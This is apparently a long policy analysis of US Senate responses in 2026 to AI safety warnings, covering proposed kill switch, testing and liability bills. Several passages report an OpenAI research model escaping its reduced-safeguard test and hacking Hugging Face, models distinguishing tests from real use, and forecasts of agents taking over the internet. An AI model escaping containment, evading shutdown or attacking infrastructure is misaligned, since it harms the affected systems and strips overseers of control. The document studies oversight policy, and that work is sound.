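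In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps:

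- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

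Amodei raised the possibility of an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay, but they did not all endorse the same things. Altman said the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had proposed that competitors review one another's models. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). In the posts that Singh and Sharma quote, none of the three named a law that Congress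 should pass. Senators can fairly say that four rival leaders supported a slower pace, but not that they agreed on legislation.

### What senators do with the warnings

Coxon's post changed the mood in Congress within days. Sam Silverman, a communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said the post was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Several researchers had testified about these dangers in 2023 and 2024, but only five senators attended the July 2023 hearing, so Silverman may be right about most politicians.

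The table shows what seven senators cited in September 2026, going by their own words and by press accounts of their letters and speeches.

| Senator | Incident cited | Forecast or opinion cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Hugging Face | Researchers' warnings of existential risk | An inquiry into OpenAI; a vote on his testing bill |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Hugging Face and Anthropic's cases | Coxon | Federal AI rules, along with bills on child safety and digital replicas |
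| John Kennedy (Republican) | None reported | Recursive self-improvement | A vote on his kill switch bill |
| Ted Cruz (Republican) | None reported | Coxon, in posts questioning his ties | Doubt about Coxon's independence |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Hugging Face | None reported | Information from OpenAI; a vote on the bill he shares with Hawley |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Hugging Face | None reported | Access to OpenAI's information for federal cybersecurity agencies |
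| Bernie Sanders (independent) | None reported | Company leaders' admissions about their technology | A ban on superintelligence |

The senators who cited the Hugging Face breach mostly wanted information or testing. Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal agencies what they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on computer infrastructure, as Solender reported. They also said that industry-led evaluations were not enough. A senator can hold all of these views without believing that superintelligence is possible.

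Sanders, from Vermont, argued that company leaders "do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control," and concluded that they should not be allowed to make it more advanced. The Hugging Face incident could support part of that argument, but his proposed ban needs a broader premise, because a breach by existing models can't by itself show that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Sanders announced his plan for the ban on September 3, before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning can't have prompted it.

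Hawley and Blackburn used both kinds of evidence. Hawley's letter to OpenAI relied mainly on the breach and METR's findings, but he also used the researchers' warnings to strengthen his case (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Blackburn opened an op-ed with Coxon's resignation, then discussed the July incidents. She wrote that Anthropic's models had "similarly" reached the internet. But OpenAI's models had broken out, while Anthropic's had been connected by mistake.

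Cruz's use of Coxon shows a weakness of relying on one person's warning, which is that opponents can question the person's motives. Cruz called the subject "scary stuff" on television, but he also shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Opponents can't raise the same doubt about a break-in that both the company responsible and its victim have confirmed, though they can still argue about what it means.

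Some senators, such as Chuck Schumer, cited no particular warning. Schumer said that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have" and wanted the whole Senate to receive a classified briefing, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted the briefing to cover how frontier models are tested, what access China has to advanced chips and how attackers could use AI against American infrastructure. None of the seven senators in the table is on record citing Amodei's botnet forecast, but most of their statements came before his essay.

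Two Republicans and two Democrats in the table cited incidents. Three Republicans and Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, used forecasts or expert opinion to argue for action. This is consistent with incidents appealing to both parties, but it is weak evidence that senators in general prefer them. Seven senators are a small sample, so a few more op-eds could change the pattern. Hawley and Blumenthal are also partners on the same bill, and reporters writing about the breach would naturally quote senators who mentioned it.

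The timing also makes it hard to separate the effects of the incidents from those of the forecasts. The Hugging Face breach had been public for seven weeks when Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen pressed Altman about it on September 9 and 10, just after Coxon resigned. Business Standard reported that lawmakers appeared to be responding to Coxon as well. Hawley instead cited "new, disturbing evidence," according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI and METR had both published their findings two weeks earlier. Coxon may have made the breach politically urgent even for senators who did not mention him.

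## Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar: rules for the gravest risks only

When Majority Leader John Thune returned from the Senate's summer break on September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on AI, reporters asked him whether AI posed an existential threat to humanity. He said there were "some potential consequential risks" and that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me," but that some people will always start "a worst-case-scenario-type conversation." He wanted Congress to act, but with a "light touch," according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Trump said the same day that existing law already gave the government enough power over AI companies.

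Thune was already negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would apply only to the most capable models and the gravest risks.

### Thune's case for a narrow law

Thune has not set out a full argument in public, but his remarks suggest one. Senators can agree that AI shouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon even if they disagree about extinction. Developers took that danger seriously enough to add safeguards in 2025. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, and a law built on one might have to halt development altogether. The country would lose much of what Thune called AI's "huge upside," and perhaps its lead over China. A law aimed at a few companies' most dangerous models would sacrifice far less. Thune said Congress could write one "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race," as quoted by Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring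 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

The approach also suits a chamber where most bills need 60 votes. Senators who think talk of superintelligence is nonsense can still vote to keep chatbots from helping terrorists, and those who fear the worst get outside testing and a way to stop a dangerous model, which would be useful if the extreme forecasts proved right.

Thune's argument is weakest in how he discounts those forecasts. People have often wrongly predicted disaster from new technology, which is a good reason to start out skeptical, but it doesn't answer the specific evidence that Amodei and others gave. The line between concrete threats and worst-case talk also moves. Before July, a story about hundreds of AI agents joining together to hack another company would have sounded like worst-case talk, but then it happened at Hugging Face.

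Thune favored light regulation before the 2026 warnings. *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (Axios, 2025) reported his view in June 2025. The bill also came before the September alarm. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the August recess. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay therefore can't have prompted the bill, though they may have made it more urgent.

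### What Cruz and Klobuchar want from it

Cruz spoke more dramatically than Thune and described a narrower bill. On September 9, he said on the daytime talk show *The View* that AI was "scary stuff." That week, he wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," as quoted in Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. His description leaves out large-scale hacking and loss of control, the risks Amodei had warned about.

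There are good reasons to start with weapons. Few senators would deny that stopping biological and nuclear attacks is a job for the federal government, and a senator can support such a law without believing that a machine could ever have aims of its own. The law would also be much narrower than the general AI regulation Cruz has resisted for years. In 2024, he tried to replace a bill authorizing the AI Safety Institute with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's executive order on AI and anything like it. No other senator supported his amendment, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Two years later, he was negotiating a bill that could let the Commerce Department send auditors into AI companies, which is a substantial change, although he has not publicly endorsed each of the reported terms.

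Marsha Blackburn, who is not part of these talks, described the effort more broadly. In *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (September 2026), she wrote that a bipartisan coalition was working on a bill about catastrophic risks that would keep AI "under human control." She did not name the senators, but she was probably referring to this bill. If so, senators had different ideas about whether it covered loss of control.

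Klobuchar put more weight on testing. Hindustan Times quoted her as saying, "It's clear we need to act now and not wait." She wanted the law to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. A company can sincerely believe it has been careful and still be wrong, and her approach would let the government check.

But government testing depends on the quality of the tests, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. The government would also need enough skilled people to keep up with several companies at once. These problems are reasons to pay for better testing, but they also mean a dangerous model could still pass.

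### What the draft would do

The sponsors had not published any text when reporters described the bill in September. The details came from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, none of them named, and the negotiators were still changing the terms. By these accounts, the draft would work roughly as follows:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
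- The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking those steps.
- The secretary could also send government auditors to test a company's products.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable," and the whole duty depends on that word. Courts in ordinary negligence cases often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this in a well-known 1947 opinion as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

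Suppose an AI failure would cause $100 billion in damage and a particular precaution would prevent it. If the chance of the failure is 1 in 1,000, Hand's formula requires the precaution if it costs less than $100 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the limit falls to $1 million. Nobody has reported that the draft uses this formula, but anyone judging whether precautions are reasonable has to estimate how likely the harm is. Thune's approach lets senators pass a law without agreeing on the forecasts, but officials and judges would then have to argue about them.

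Industry custom would be a poor substitute. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and if competition led them all to skip the same safeguard, skipping it could start to look reasonable.

The meaning of "catastrophic" was also unclear. The reports gave no number of deaths or amount of damage, and did not establish whether a cyberattack or a loss of control would qualify. They also gave no technical test for which models the bill would cover, and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI only as examples of companies whose models might be advanced enough.

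The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model, or exactly what role the courts would play. If the government can block a release and the company then has to sue, the model stays off the market while the case continues. Requiring the government to persuade a judge first may expose the public to a dangerous model in the meantime. The September reports point toward letting the government block first, but leave unclear whether a judge could let a company release its model during an appeal.

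Even without this law, the Trump administration forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a standoff that ended when the administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that dislikes new federal powers might still prefer a law with a clear standard and a right to go to court.

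### If a model escaped from a test

OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much would have depended on the missing definitions if the draft had been law by the spring of 2026.

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered developer, but a research model that it used only internally did most of the hacking. The reported duty applies to the design of "products," and the blocking power applies to a model's "release." A developer could argue that an internal research model was not a product and had not been released. Unless the final text covers internal use, the rules might not apply to such a model.

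The next issue would be whether the escape involved a catastrophic risk. It had nothing to do with biological or nuclear weapons, so the bill as Cruz described it would not cover it. Under a broader definition, OpenAI might still have breached a duty to prevent catastrophe even though the damage was small, because that duty would depend on what could have gone wrong.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI would have to show that its precautions were reasonable. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and there is a good case for doing that in a secure environment. But an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the attack, and that would be harder to defend. The commerce secretary could demand records of how OpenAI isolated the test, who was watching it, and what the company did after the discovery. Auditors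 could then test the company's products themselves.

But the secretary would first have to know that something had happened. The September reports mention no duty to tell the government about an escape. Without such a rule, the secretary might have had no reason to ask about the May discovery until after the break-in. The secretary could have made routine demands before then, but would have learned of the discovery only by asking the right question.

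Once OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, the government could have tried to block the release of a related model. OpenAI could have gone to court and argued, as it did in public, that the test conditions didn't reflect its normal products. A judge would have had to decide how far the results of an experiment with reduced safeguards apply to a product that still has them.

The earlier Thune-Klobuchar bill would probably have done even less about this escape. Aides told Roll Call that the new draft builds on that bill, which the Commerce Committee approved in 2024, but the two are very different. The older bill would have regulated AI by how people used it and let companies with the most sensitive uses certify their own compliance. Rules based on use don't easily cover a hacking test inside a laboratory.

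Self-certification is cheap, can cover many companies, and doesn't require the government to hire many AI specialists. It works best when a company understands its own system and has reason to be honest about it. OpenAI's assumptions about its test environment turned out to be wrong, so it could have signed a certificate in good faith and still had an escape. The new draft would let the government ask for evidence and check it, but only for the most advanced models.

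### Objections to the draft

Some critics think the draft is too weak. Maria Cantwell, who wants independent testing, has given the negotiators feedback but opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she has since unveiled her own framework for catastrophic risks. Klobuchar responds to the critics that the bill would make companies submit to real testing. That may not satisfy Cantwell, because the sponsors had not settled who would run the tests. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, called that question the main dispute over the draft.

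Critics on the other side fear that federal rules would slow American companies. Thune replies that a law limited to the gravest threats would not. That is plausible for a duty to test whether models help with biological weapons, since some developers already run such tests. It is less certain for the blocking power, because even a short delay could be expensive in a fast-moving industry. Whether such delays are worth it depends on how often officials would use the power and how good their reasons would be, and nobody can know that from the reported terms.

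Anthropic also objected, although its chief executive had asked for mandatory outside evaluation. It wanted the law to require public disclosure of risks, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop doing something. This account comes from Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a brief summary of reporting by the Washington outlet Punchbowl, whose sources said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when the disagreement with Anthropic put it on hold.

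In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. It fills in several of the blanks in the Senate version.

| | Senate draft, as described in September | Anthropic's draft, as described in October |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risks; Cruz named biological and nuclear threats | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models evading their developers' controls |
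| Threshold for blocking a model | The government considers it unsafe; no numbers reported | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
| Testing | Work with government experts; government auditors | Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay |
| Who stops a model | The government, with a right of challenge in court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

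Anthropic's numbers make its draft more predictable, but they also set a high threshold for action. The Hugging Face break-in caused little damage, so the government would have had to show that something far worse was imminent before a judge could stop the model. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. These reports would help with the secretary's lack of information, but only on problems that evaluators had found.

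Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the department was meant to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with support from an independent evaluator. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprinted Cimino's defense and argued that the draft as a whole was too weak. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, such as an official punishing a firm for political reasons. But it would also take time, and evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive late or be hard to explain to a court.

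### No bill by December

On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the sponsors might introduce their bill as soon as the following week. Four days later, Thune said he hoped to reintroduce it "soon." On September 15 he called it the "right approach" but said he would have to see whether it got "any traction" with everything else going on.

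Republicans were not in a hurry. Several senators told Roll Call that the party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said he didn't see a solution that was ready for a vote, and pointed to the short calendar and other priorities. Thune could have brought the bill to the floor once it existed, but he gave no sign that he would make time for it.

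Cruz had also canceled a committee markup planned for before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said the two parties had not reached agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck," the session between the November election and the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

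After the election, Cruz expressed hope in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. News coverage from November and early December does not mention the bill being introduced or marked up. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts in circulation, some of them bipartisan, but no clear agreement on what a final law should contain.

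Unless the bill becomes law by January 3, the sponsors will have to start again in a Senate that Democrats control. The new majority will need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster. A bill similar to this draft might win those votes, but Cantwell, the expected Commerce chair, wants something stronger.

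## Senators who think the warnings overstated or rules premature

Several Republican senators weren't ready for an AI law in September 2026, unlike John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who all wanted one but argued over details. Their reasons differed. Bernie Moreno of Ohio disputed the danger itself, calling the fears "irrational." Rand Paul argued that Congress didn't understand the technology well enough to regulate it, which could be true even if the danger is real. Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted companies to write the first rules, and John Barrasso saw no proposal ready for a vote.

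### Are the fears irrational?

Moreno's word describes how the alarm spread better than it describes the people who raised it. Lawmakers of both parties rushed to act after Jacob Coxon's thread spread on X, though the thread reported no new incident or experiment. Anyone who changed his mind about extinction because a post went viral was not weighing evidence carefully. The probability estimates are also rough. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgment, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a better one.

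But a rough estimate can be too low as well as too high. Hubinger said he was worried because Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A senator who calls that worry irrational should be able to explain why a company could build such a system safely without a plan, or why nobody will be able to build one soon. Even a good explanation wouldn't settle whether to legislate, because someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly could still support testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

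### Kennedy asks for an emergency button

John Kennedy thought the Senate could pass something small at once, but *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted him as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and likely in the lame-duck session too. He considered his own idea the only one that could pass soon, though he didn't know whether anyone would object. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* reported that he was already meeting resistance from both parties.

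As Kennedy described it, his AI Emergency Button Act would mainly have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The model's developer would control the switch, and the federal government would not decide whether to use it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* quotes him calling the device "basically an emergency shut-off."

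On September 16, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, saying he wanted to balance innovation and public safety. He conceded that the bill was imperfect but thought it necessary because lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts" to deal with the issue.

Paul objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, as Anews reported. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards.

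Kennedy rejected the committee, arguing that another congressional study could delay action further. Paul's objection blocked the bill. The next day, Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy," according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

### Would a search engine need a kill switch?

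The bill as Kennedy described it would not cover Paul's examples, such as software that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. Kennedy spoke of "advanced" models, and Lower (2026), in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, quotes him describing systems that could become "an independent species."

But a court would go by the words of the statute, and press accounts of the bill give no definition of "advanced." The term is also hard to define, because the same general-purpose model can power a search engine, a hospital's software and a team of autonomous agents. If the law covered that model, its developer would have to build the switch, not the doctor. But if the developer ever used the switch, the doctor's prescription software would stop working along with everything else that ran on the model, so Paul's question is still relevant to who a sudden shutdown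 would hurt.

A House bill deals with both difficulties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a powerful model, which would leave out a doctor's office and most software firms. *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill's text from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists steps short of a full shutdown, such as restricting a single capability or moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup or an earlier version. The text also addresses the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

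A similar definition would have addressed most of Paul's complaint about breadth. But in the published accounts he asked for a committee rather than a definition, which suggests that better drafting alone would not have won his support.

### Forty months of study

There is a good case for hearing from experts first. A badly written rule for a technology that many businesses use could be expensive, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Kennedy's bill had also moved very fast. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, reported that Kennedy planned to introduce it the same Wednesday he went to the floor. If he did, most senators had little time to read it, and no committee had a chance to amend it.

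The engineering is also unsettled. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no red button exists. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Congress would be requiring a device that nobody can promise will work in the emergency Kennedy had in mind. At the Senate's first hearing with Sam Altman, Kennedy himself had worried about hasty regulation.

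But that hearing took place on May 16, 2023, 40 months before Paul asked for more study. Since then, senators had held more hearings, attended Chuck Schumer's forums and published a roadmap that called for more study. They had already heard a proposal for a kill switch, from Stuart Russell in July 2023. Paul didn't need a new committee to begin, because he could hold hearings as chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

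Senators could still learn something from a new study, because the July 2026 break-ins left detailed records, whereas the earlier sessions relied heavily on forecasts. Investigators could use those records to work out how quickly a shutdown has to happen and which warning signs should trigger one. A few months of this work might lead to a much better bill if the committee had a deadline and had to draft one. The accounts of Paul's offer mention neither requirement.

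Without a deadline, the risk of waiting depends on how fast AI improves. Dario Amodei had just warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. A committee that started in the fall of 2026 and took a year would report at about the end of that period. The Senate loses little by waiting unless Amodei is right, in which case the danger would arrive before the committee finished its study.

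### What the button would have done

Kennedy's impatience is easier to defend than his bill. Congress had met for years without passing guardrails for AI development, and Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Warner is right, a senator should use such a moment even if he has only a rough bill. Congress can amend a weak law later, but it may not get another chance to pass one until something worse happens.

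It is hard to tell how much this law would have done, because the published accounts don't say how fast the switch would have to work, who would test it, when a company would have to use it, or what the penalty would be for not having one.

OpenAI could already stop its models before the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not prevent the attack, even though staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. A second way of stopping them would not have helped unless somebody had decided to use it. Kennedy's rule covers models that companies sell, so it might not have applied to the internal research model that did most of the hacking. A developer's off switch would also do little to stop a model published for anyone to download, because the copies would run on other people's computers.

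The requirement could still have had some value. To comply, a company might have had to work out in advance how to find and halt every running copy of a model, which would be much harder during an emergency. Such a plan would also have helped with ordinary malfunctions, where the system doesn't resist being turned off. Compliance would have cost little for companies that already had such plans.

Letting the company control the switch creates a conflict of interest, because turning off a popular model costs its owner money. The House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model causes catastrophic harm, and a company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. That would reduce the risk of a company waiting too long, but officials could abuse the power or act on bad information. Republicans who distrust federal agencies have good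 reason to prefer Kennedy's version.

The House bill also offers a compromise between Kennedy and Paul. It would give officials 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. Congress could impose the basic duty first, as Kennedy wants, and leave experts to work out the engineering by a fixed date. Paul would get the expert input he wants, but he would have to accept the mandate before that work was finished.

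### Tillis would let companies go first

Tillis disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax, but he didn't want Congress to write the first rules. He told Roll Call that the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Under his proposal, companies would also say what they needed from government to ensure that anyone who broke the rules faced a consequence. "We could codify some of them," he said.

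The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an odd model for self-regulation, since the government ran it. But the plan has advantages. The companies know their systems better than Senate staff do, and they can revise a testing standard in weeks. A rule that several of them already follow is also less likely to be unworkable. A statute might make self-regulation stronger, since Amodei had said that some agreements among competitors to limit the pace of development would be legally difficult without government help.

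The weakness of Tillis's plan is that companies would choose which problems the rules covered. They might leave out whatever was most expensive to fix, or write standards that only the largest firms could afford. Congress could add the missing parts only if it had enough expertise to notice them, and the plan is based on the idea that the industry has that expertise. The companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House later that month. Because Tillis is retiring, other senators would have to turn any of them into law.

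House Speaker Mike Johnson used similar language but wanted less government involvement than Tillis did. He said companies "can self-police" and didn't need the government to tell them to slow down. Tillis wanted consequences for companies that broke the rules, and thought Congress might have to write some of those rules into law.

### Barrasso's calendar

Barrasso, who as majority whip has to think about votes and floor time, said he didn't see a solution far enough along to get a vote. That objection doesn't depend on any view of superintelligence. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, made the same point more bluntly. Stanciuc reports that Scott listed unfinished work, including election security and a budget, and then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

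This was a fair description of mid-September. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had published no text, and little floor time was left before the election. A failed vote might also have made a later compromise harder, since senators who had voted no just before the election would have had to explain changing their minds.

But party leaders help decide when a bill is ready, because they choose what gets floor time and can press committee chairs to settle their differences. If leaders wait for an agreement before making AI a priority, senators have less reason to reach one. The shortage of time also can't explain everything. In early December, after the election, there was still no clear agreement on what a law should contain, and Kennedy's request would have taken almost no floor time if nobody had objected.

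### "No appetite in my caucus"

Trump and Johnson made it riskier for Senate Republicans to support a bill. On September 14, two days before Kennedy went to the floor, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. A Republican who backed new rules would have been contradicting the president less than two months before an election, for a bill that Trump might veto or Johnson could let expire in the House. Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because it would lose its edge over China. Neither Kennedy's bill nor Thune's would have imposed a moratorium, but senators had little reason to expect Johnson to make time for either.

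It is hard to know how many Republicans held back because of Trump and how many agreed with him. Tillis, who won't face voters again, was free to reject the word "hoax." Paul probably wasn't deferring to Trump. In June 2025 he had opposed House Republicans' attempt to freeze state AI laws through Trump's main budget bill, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul joins growing Republican Senate opposition to AI moratorium proposal* (2025).

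Kennedy thought many other Republicans shared Paul's reluctance. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told Fox News. Lower, writing for the conservative site RedState, also saw agreement among Republicans but called it a "happy consensus."

Both descriptions were too broad. Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill, Marsha Blackburn was calling for federal rules, and Josh Hawley had been asking his colleagues for compulsory testing since September 2025. Kennedy's description was more accurate if he meant the caucus as a whole, which had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch the day before his request.

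## Senators who want compulsory testing and liability

Josh Hawley wants the government to test the most powerful models, and he wants the people who build and run AI agents to be liable for the damage those agents do. This makes him an exception to John Kennedy's description of a Republican caucus that does not want AI rules. His main partners are two Connecticut Democrats, Richard Blumenthal on testing and Chris Murphy on liability.

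### What the testing bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. Few organizations can afford to train a model on that scale, but the bill could also cover a small company that substantially modifies a large model someone else has published.

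The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it. This keeps an agency from expanding its own authority, but it also makes the threshold slow to change, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. The choice makes some sense because the department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and already has supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. Its testers would attack a model's safeguards as skilled criminals or spies might, and estimate how likely the model was to cause various kinds of harm. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent experts.

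Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), described developers submitting information before they deploy a system. The bill sets no such schedule, so the timing would depend on when the department asked.

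The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who has only taken steps to start a training run, so the department could ask about an unreleased model if it was large enough. That might include the internal research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. The draft from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar may not cover unreleased models. A government collection of weights from several companies would be a very attractive target for thieves, though, and the bill contains no specific rules for protecting it.

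Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware, and advise on whether Congress should create a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal called for licensing outright in their 2023 framework, but now they would have the department gather test results before recommending how licensing should work. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

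Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. The sponsors would be unlikely to deny that it would lead to more, since their bill would order the department to draft the next stage, though Congress would still have to pass it. The *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new money. Testing several companies' best models would take a large and expensive staff.

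### Superintelligence and loss of control, as the bill defines them

Under the bill, artificial superintelligence is AI that has three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity."

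The ability requirement is fairly low, since a system only has to match people at most tasks. The control requirement is stranger, because it excludes a system that outperforms every human scientist but cannot change itself. This suits a bill about danger, but developers could argue that their safeguards put a system outside the definition.

The department would have to assess whether systems under human control could reach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization," though the bill itself would not nationalize anything.

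The bill defines loss of control much more loosely. A system meets the definition if it behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, or does any of several other things. An AI program that deleted the wrong files would qualify, though it would fall far short of the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The loose definition does little harm while the department is only collecting data, because small failures may be early signs of large ones. It would matter much more if Congress later copied it into a licensing law, since a company might then lose its license over almost any software bug.

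The bill also treats "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an AI incident. Hawley's greatest fear in 2023 was that a few corporations would control AI, and the bill covers that risk along with weapons and rogue machines. Testers can run an experiment to see whether a model will break out of a sealed computer, but they can't run one to see whether it will erode the labor market.

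### A year without a vote

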